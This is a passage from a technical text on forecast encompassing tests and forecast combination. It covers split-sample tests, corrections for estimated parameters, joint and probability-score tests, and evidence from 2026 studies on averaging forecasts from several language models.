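The split also creates a weakness. Under the null, both errors equal the same shock u in large samples, and the numerator reduces to

(m/n − ½) × (average of u² in the first part − average of u² in the rest)

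The test statistic compares the size of early and late errors, and its expected value is zero only if the shock's average variance is the same in both parts, as Pitarakis assumes. Suppose there are 100 forecasts, split after the first 45, with normal errors whose variance is 50% higher after the split. Even with the correct standard error, the statistic then averages about 1.4 when the null is true, and a 5% test rejects about 40% of the time. If the variance falls instead, the test loses power.

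Pitarakis applied the test to year-ahead inflation in 23 countries to see whether average inflation across the countries improves on forecasts from a country's own past inflation. For Denmark, the p-value was 0.43 with a split at 40% and below 0.001 with a split at 45%. The same change in the split took Greece's p-value from 0.11 to below 0.001. Anyone using this test should first check whether the errors changed in size, then report results for several splits.

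### Estimated coefficients in models that are not nested

Estimation noise can also distort inference when neither model contains the other. A forecaster who fits both models once and then makes many forecasts carries the same coefficient errors into all of them. Making more forecasts shrinks the ordinary standard error of the combining weight without averaging out the coefficient errors.

West (2000), in *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing*, calculated how much this matters in an example where the outcome is the average of two inputs plus a shock. The inputs have a correlation of 0.6, and each model uses one of them. He regressed the outcome on both forecasts with free weights and calculated how often a 95% confidence interval contains the true weight on model 2 in large samples.

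| P/R | Coverage, shock variance 0.01 | Coverage, shock variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 93% |
| 1 | 61% | 92% |
| 2 | 48% | 88% |
| 5 | 32% | 79% |

The distortion is worst when the models fit well, because the outcome then has little noise to mask the coefficient errors. In the same example, if model 1 encompasses model 2, the interval has the correct coverage at every value of P/R. This result is specific to a model with one input and applies only to the weight on model 2.

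West's remedy adds P/R times the effect of the coefficient noise to the usual variance. It worked well in simulations of this example, with coverage generally close to 95%, but coverage fell as low as 67% when one model used an input and the other used its logarithm. In a version of that problem with forecasts and weights fitted to the same data, bootstrapping the corrected interval raised coverage from 76% to about 84%.

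West (2001), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing When Forecasts Depend on Estimated Regression Parameters*, compared the standard test with one that corrects for estimation error in the regression coefficients. The standard test worked relatively well when the sample contained very few forecast errors. Otherwise, the corrected test was comparable or better. This fits the formula, because the term the standard test omits is small when P, the number of forecast errors, is small.

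The right interval also depends on which weight the forecaster wants to estimate. West's interval is for the weight that would be optimal if the models' true coefficients were known. A forecaster who will keep using the same fitted coefficients wants the best weight for those particular forecasts, and the ordinary robust standard error is appropriate for that weight.

### Remedies for a negative variance estimate

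The variance estimate in the standard test can be negative in short records of multi-period forecasts. Harvey and colleagues compared several remedies. The table gives results for 16 forecasts made five periods ahead with moderate serial correlation, where the estimate was negative in about 13% of samples. The tests are at the 10% level, and power is again calculated with adjusted critical values.

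| Response to a negative estimate | True nulls rejected | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as zero | 18% | not computed |
| Do not reject | 12% | 46% |
| Ignore the covariances | 13% | 50% |
| Switch to declining weights on the covariances | 15% | 47% |
| Use declining weights in every sample | 18% | 54% |
| Use the slowest cycles in every sample | 12% | 53% |

Coroneo and Iacone's method, in the last row, combines few false rejections with good power. To compute it, let d be the usual product e1(e1 − e2) for forecasts t = 1 to T. For each whole number j from 1 to m, calculate

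A = sum of d·cos(2πjt/T), B = sum of d·sin(2πjt/T)

and then (A² + B²)/T. The average of these m values is the variance estimate. The test statistic is √T times the mean of d, divided by the square root of this estimate. With only eight forecasts made three or more periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues recommend setting m to 1.

The airline forecasts are for only one month ahead, so they don't need this method, but they show how much evidence it requires to reject a null. With twelve errors, m is 2 and the 5% critical value is 2.13. The statistic for the null that Box-Jenkins encompasses exponential smoothing is 2.15, so the earlier rejection of that null barely holds. The statistic for the reverse null is 1.00.

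### Several rivals at once

Testing model 1 separately against each of five rival models at the 5% level gives up to a 25% chance of at least one false rejection when model 1 encompasses all five. Harvey and Newbold proposed a joint test in 2000 that keeps the overall chance near 5%.

For rival j, let dj = e1(e1 − ej). When the weights sum to one, model 1 encompasses the whole group exactly when every dj has an expected value of zero. Let r be the number of rivals, D the column of the r sample means, and S the matrix of sample variances and covariances of the dj, computed with T − 1 in the denominator. For forecasts one period ahead, the statistic is

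F = [(T − r) / (r(T − 1))] × T·D′S⁻¹D

The critical values for the statistic F come from an F distribution with r and T − r degrees of freedom, where r is the number of rivals and T is the number of forecasts. With one rival, F is the square of an ordinary t-statistic for the mean of d. With five rivals and 20 forecasts, the 5% critical value is 2.90.

Because the statistic is quadratic, a negative mean counts as evidence against the null just as a positive one does. A rejection may therefore come from a rival whose best weight is negative, which is no use in a convex combination, so the signs of the means need checking. A simpler alternative is to run the five one-sided tests at the 1% level each, which limits the overall chance of a false rejection to 5%. Harvey and colleagues warn that at longer horizons the joint test may face the matrix version of the negative-variance problem.

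Comparing forecasts in pairs doesn't settle whether to drop one from a pool. In the earlier example with three equally accurate forecasts, no single rival encompasses the first forecast, yet the best nonnegative weights for all three give it zero weight. To decide whether a forecast is redundant in a pool, the forecaster has to test its weight in a regression that includes the whole pool.

### Probability forecasts

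As noted earlier, the standard test also works for probability forecasts under the squared score. If the outcome y is 1 or 0 and the forecasts are p1 and p2, the product to average is

d = (y − p1)(p2 − p1)

Clements and Harvey also cover the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the combined probability is (1 − w)p1 + w·p2. Differentiating its logarithmic score with respect to w, at w = 0, gives

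d = (y − p1)(p2 − p1) / [p1(1 − p1)]

If the average of d is positive, a small weight on model 2 improves the score. If it is zero or negative, no convex combination improves on model 1, because the score is concave in w.

The two versions differ only in the denominator, which is the variance of the outcome if p1 is the true probability. The logarithmic version gives more weight to periods when p1 is close to 0 or 1. It multiplies the squared-score product by 4 when p1 = 0.5 and by 51 when p1 = 0.02. If model 1 gives a recession a 2% chance, model 2 gives it 10%, and a recession follows, d is 0.08 under the squared score and 4 under the logarithmic score.

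A few surprising outcomes can determine the result of the logarithmic test, and it breaks down if model 1 gives zero probability to something that happens. The squared version is safer with a short record, but the logarithmic version is better suited to a forecaster who cares about confident mistakes.

### Does dropping encompassed forecasts improve combinations?

An obvious use of these tests is to drop encompassed forecasts and average the rest. With two models, this means averaging them only when the test rejects the null that model 1 encompasses model 2. The expected change in MSE is then the chance that the test rejects times the effect of averaging.

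The next table applies this rule to the earlier pairs of models, assuming 40 past errors that are normally distributed and unrelated over time. The last column instead shows the results of averaging the forecasts unless the estimated weight on model 2 is significantly below one quarter at the 5% level. The threshold is one quarter because the simple average beats model 1 when the optimal weight on model 2 is above that. Figures are changes relative to model 1.

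| ρ | k | Always average | Average only if the encompassing test rejects | Average unless the weight is clearly below one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −2.5% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.02 | −0.5% | −0.1% | −0.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.10 | +7.5% | under +0.1% | +4.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | −25% | −22% | −25% |
| 0.50 | 1.40 | +9.0% | +3.9% | +7.9% |

The encompassing test protects well against the redundant model in the third row, but it loses most of the gain from combining in the first. The reversed test keeps that gain but protects much less well against the redundant model. With 40 errors, neither rule can do both, so the choice depends on whether including a redundant model or leaving out a useful one is the more likely mistake. When the models have been about equally accurate, requiring a rejection before averaging is too strict.

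In one of their simulations, Costantini and colleagues generated data from a DSGE model, a macroeconomic model based on the decisions of households and firms. The forecaster did not know this model and instead used four linear time-series models, one of which summarised many series in a few common factors. The test-based combinations hardly improved on a simple average one period ahead, but they were clearly better at horizons beyond two periods.

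Their later experiment, which used a more realistic simulated economy, gave the mixed results reported earlier. In it, they also tried merging the test-based weights with Bates-Granger weights. When they applied the methods to real data, the simple average did best, and they suggest it may be the most robust choice for real series.

Hendry and Clements point out that a shift can make an encompassed forecast the best one. This could explain why the test-based rule did well on simulated data but the simple average did best on real data, since data generated by one fixed model contain no shifts. A single application cannot confirm this, because noisy tests could also explain the result. Still, a test-based rule that does well only in a stable simulated economy is weak grounds for discarding a forecast permanently. It is safer to keep recording the dropped model's errors and to repeat the test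 after any apparent break.

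## What happens when the forecasters are language models

Large language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their developers tune them in similar ways. Asking several models the same question and averaging their answers is easy, and several studies from 2026 measure how much averaging improves the forecast.

### The Brier score

In most of these studies, each forecast is the probability that an event will happen. The Brier score is the MSE of these forecasts when the outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. A weighted average of probabilities is still a probability, so the earlier formulas with M1, M2 and C apply unchanged.

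Error correlations are harder to interpret for yes-or-no questions. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so two forecasts can never miss in opposite directions. Chance also contributes to every error. Even someone who knows that an event has a 70% probability expects a Brier score of 0.21. This random component is the shared shock in Elliott's analysis, and it can produce very high correlations on its own. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, and their numbers vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, although neither copied the other or made the same mistake.

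### How strongly the models' errors correlate

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and compared their forecasts with those of the site's human crowd.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
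| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average overestimate of the probability | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.140 | not reported |

The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs, with a mean of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones, although Spiro gives about 1.3. Some models' training text may have included the answers, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were confident and right, and the mean correlation was 0.78. This filter probably also removes easy questions that the models would have got right without seeing the answers, which makes their scores on the remaining questions look worse.

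Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that other research found among people, but those people answered different questions. Economists in the US SPF had error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for output growth. A better check is to subtract the part of the MSE that is due to chance. The crowd's score of 0.084 is a rough upper limit on that part, since it also includes the crowd's own mistakes. Subtracting 0.084 from the models' error variances and covariances leaves a correlation of about 0.5, and subtracting less would leave a higher one. The models therefore seem to share a good part of their avoidable errors.

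Averaging the three models helps because they are similarly accurate, even though Spiro concludes that they act as a single oracle with noise. His figures imply a Brier score of about 0.150 for the simple average, 7% below Claude's. Adding GPT-4o to an average of Claude and Gemini barely changes the score. All three models overestimate probabilities, so their average does too, by 0.11. Removing this bias in hindsight would lower the average's Brier score to about 0.138.

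In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 models and measured the errors in powers of ten. Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of fixed quantities, such as how much coffee the participants drank at a conference, so the correct answers don't depend on future chance events.

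| Source of the answers | Error correlation | What 30 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.91 | 1.10 independent answers |
| Different models | 0.59 | 1.65 independent answers |

Asking one model thirty times and averaging the answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Different models' errors were less correlated, but when Fortuna and Bertalanič scored all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, none was significantly more accurate than an ensemble made up only of the most accurate model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to the average of their single-model ensembles, but the mixture was not clearly better than the best of those ensembles.

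Among the five-model mixtures, error depended almost entirely on the members' accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were (−0.10). In separate tests, when models revised their answers after seeing each other's, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the members' shared error stayed the same. These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

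The earlier floor on the MSE of a simple average has a counterpart for yes-or-no answers. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model errs when a hidden normal variable falls below a threshold, and that these variables all have the same correlation ρ. If each model is wrong a share ε of the time, the error rate of even the best combining rule approaches

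Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is about 14% at ρ = 0.6 and about 19% at ρ = 0.9. Their experiments covered question answering and the classification of film reviews, so they support this model of correlated errors but do not test forecasting.

### A tournament in which most ensembles lost

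In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and everyone made their predictions while fundraising was still under way, so nobody could have known the answers. Everyone saw the same summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and its choices produced a ranking. The table shows each ranking's correlation with the money raised.

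| Forecaster | Rank correlation with outcome |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best human, an investor with MBA training | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best human combined | 0.67 |

Three combinations did worse than Gemini alone: the top three models, all the models, and all the models plus the people. The study's abstract says that no ensemble outperformed the best model, but the pair of strong models beat it by 0.03. With only 30 projects, that difference is not statistically significant.

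The two pairs illustrate why equal weights can fail. If two standardised rankings have correlations a and b with the outcome and s with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of roughly

(a + b) / √(2 + 2s)

Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini improves on Gemini alone if s is below about 0.92, but combining Gemini with the human does so only if s is below about 0.29. The result of 0.67 implies that s was about 0.58, the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for the experts and the leading models. At that value, the best weight on the human is only about 5%, so giving the human half the weight would necessarily make the forecast worse than Gemini alone.

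The comparison also puts the ensembles at a disadvantage because it picks the best model after the outcomes are known. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' performance ranking correlated at only 0.54 with their ranking in the first. Someone choosing one model in advance could easily have picked a worse one than Gemini.

### Weaker pairs that beat the best model

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether combining two weaker models can match a stronger third model. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts before the questions resolve, which largely rules out memorised answers. The data cover 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, and the members of each group share more than 1,000 questions. They fitted the weights on half of each group's questions and scored the combinations on the other half.

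| Combining rule | Groups with a pair that matches or beats the strongest model | Share of all pairs that do so | Share of pairs that match or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |

Peng and colleagues found a successful pair in 11 of 16 groups, but only the weights came from separate data. They chose both the strongest model and the best pair by their scores on the test questions. A group has about 70 pairs on average and at most 18 single models, so the best pair probably benefits more from luck than the strongest model does. The result therefore shows that a successful pair existed in 11 groups, not that a forecaster could have identified it beforehand.

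The figures for all pairs do not depend on choosing a winning pair. Choosing the strongest model by its results on the test questions makes it harder to beat, so 28% may be a little low. The last column is closest to the usual decision about two models, because it compares each combination with the better of its members. The simple average matched or beat that member in about two-thirds of pairs.

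Some of the gain from learned weights comes from rescaling the probabilities rather than from combining models, because these weights don't have to sum to one. In one group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together scored 0.152, compared with 0.180 for the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus. Their weights were 0.45 and 0.23, so if both models forecast 60%, the combined forecast was 41%. This corrects the kind of overestimation that Spiro found. In a separate analysis of financial questions, the second model in one group's best pair had a weight of zero. Multiplying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probabilities by 0.54 produced a score of 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the strongest model.

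Peng and colleagues checked for this by recalibrating each weaker model on its own. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2. A second model therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration in most groups. The check is inconclusive because it rescaled the single models differently from the pairs and left the strongest model uncorrected. A cleaner test would recalibrate every model, then combine them with weights that sum to one.

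The random split is another weakness. Some questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one, and the split could put these parts in different halves of the data. The separate analyses of politics and finance kept each question's parts together and still found successful pairs in 8 of 12 politics groups and all 9 finance groups. However, the strongest models in finance scored between 0.210 and 0.247, not much better than always answering 0.5.

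### When the models have already seen the answers

A model whose training data runs to August 2025 may have been trained on the result of a question that resolved that June. It may then answer from memory, so its error on that question is a poor guide to how well it will forecast open ones. Because of this problem, called contamination, a model's past errors may not be held-out errors, even on questions that were not used to fit the combining weights.

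*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) measured the effect with 15 models and questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. The models answered from training knowledge, without searching the internet. Eleven of them had training periods that included some of the questions' resolution dates, and all 11 were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those questions. Douven then compared the average forecast of ten models that run on their providers' servers with that of five small models that run on an ordinary computer. Questions were clean if they resolved after every model's training data ended.

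| | Brier score, 208 original questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten server-based models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Average of five small local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Gap | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The gap shrank because the server-based models did much worse on clean questions, while the small models' score hardly changed. Nearly half of the clean questions were added to the original set, but the gap was still only 13.4% on the clean questions from the original set. In the rankings, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

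Contamination distorts the weights most when one model has seen more of the answers than the other. Suppose two models each score 0.20 on new questions, with unbiased errors that have a correlation of 0.8. Equal weights are optimal and lower the score to 0.18. Suppose also that model 1 has memorised the answers to half the questions used to fit the weights and makes no error on them. On the fitting questions, M1 is 0.10, M2 is 0.20 and C is 0.08, so the formula gives model 2 a weight of 0.14. That weight gives a score of 0.19 on new questions, so about half the gain from combining is lost.

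Douven's learned combinations had this handicap. He fitted them on 160 earlier questions that some models may have seen, then tested them on the 94 clean ones.

| Method | Brier score on clean questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the 15 forecasts | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model, but so would always answering 0.5, which would also have beaten the neural network. The logistic regression beat that constant forecast by only about 4%. It did extract some information, because it gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, while the simple average did no better than chance. It was closer to the outcome than the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage over the average came from large improvements on some of them.

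Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Douven takes this as evidence that the method uses differences between the models' errors instead of picking the best models. That is plausible, but a combination with negative weights is not convex, so the result does not show a gain from a convex combination. Fifteen weights are also a lot to estimate from 160 questions, and they might change considerably if the fitting questions were clean.

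The safest past errors to use come from forecasts recorded before the outcome was known. Among old questions, the next best are those that resolved after the latest training cutoff of any model in the combination. Replacing a model with a newer version can rule out some of these questions, so the set of usable questions may stay small.

### Which conditions separate gain from no gain

| Test | Information given to the models | Weights | Questions scored | Result |
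|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter projects | Same summaries | Equal | 30 | One strong pair slightly better than the best model, larger groups worse |
| Fermi problems | Same questions | Equal | 529 | No mixture significantly better than the best model |
| ForecastBench pairs | Prompts and information varied | Learned, with any sum | About 500–1,500 per group | 28% of weaker pairs matched or beat the strongest model |
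| Manifold questions | Training knowledge only | Learned, some negative | 94 | Better than every model, slightly better than always 0.5 |

These tests differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but equal weights seem to depend most on the forecasters being similarly accurate. In the Kickstarter tournament, the two forecasters in the strong pair were nearly equal in accuracy, and adding weaker forecasters made the ranking worse. Accuracy also mattered most in the Fermi mixtures. This fits the earlier result that when errors are highly correlated, a fairly small gap in RMSE is enough to stop a simple average from helping.

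Using different models helps more than sampling one model repeatedly. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tried every way of dividing five forecasts per question among a set of models, and the best allocation used four different ones. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), three models with different patterns of behaviour did better than a vote among all 25, with 88% fewer model calls. The vote is easier to beat than the best single model, though. Models from different companies or families may still make similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not show that errors were more similar within families than between them.

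There is less evidence on giving models different information, although the earlier theory suggests it should help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that giving each model its own share of the evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model. None of the four tests in the table compares separate evidence with shared evidence while keeping the models the same.

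The number of questions matters mainly when the weights are learned. With 500 independent fitting questions, estimating one weight raises the MSE by about 0.2%. Fitting 15 unrestricted weights on 160 questions raises it by roughly 10%, although penalising large weights, as Douven did, reduces the increase.

### Adding models to a market price or a human crowd

A forecaster who already has a market price or a crowd forecast needs to know whether adding a model's forecast would improve it. Spiro and Douven both show that the human forecasts were much more accurate than the models', but neither tests this. In Douven's data, the market price in August 2025, the latest training cutoff of any model, scored 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the models' average. The error ratio is about 1.42, so the models would get a positive optimal weight if the correlation between their errors and the market's were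 below about 0.70. For Claude and the Metaculus crowd in Spiro's data, the limit is about 0.72. Neither study reports these correlations.

Spiro's second analysis comes close to an encompassing test. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he calculated the crowd's error just before the launch and the gap between the models' forecast and the crowd's. Regressing the error on the gap would estimate the models' optimal weight. Spiro instead used them to test whether the crowd later moved towards the models, and found no significant movement beyond its general movement towards the outcome. The regression would not be a fair test here either, because the models made their forecasts in 2025 and could have learned about events after November 2022.

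For a fair test, the forecaster would record the market price and the language model's forecast at the same moment, while the question is still open. Once enough questions have resolved, the forecaster can apply the encompassing test for probabilities, with the market as model 1. If the language model has seen the price, its forecast may partly copy it. The test is still valid, because the language model can get weight only through its departures from the price.
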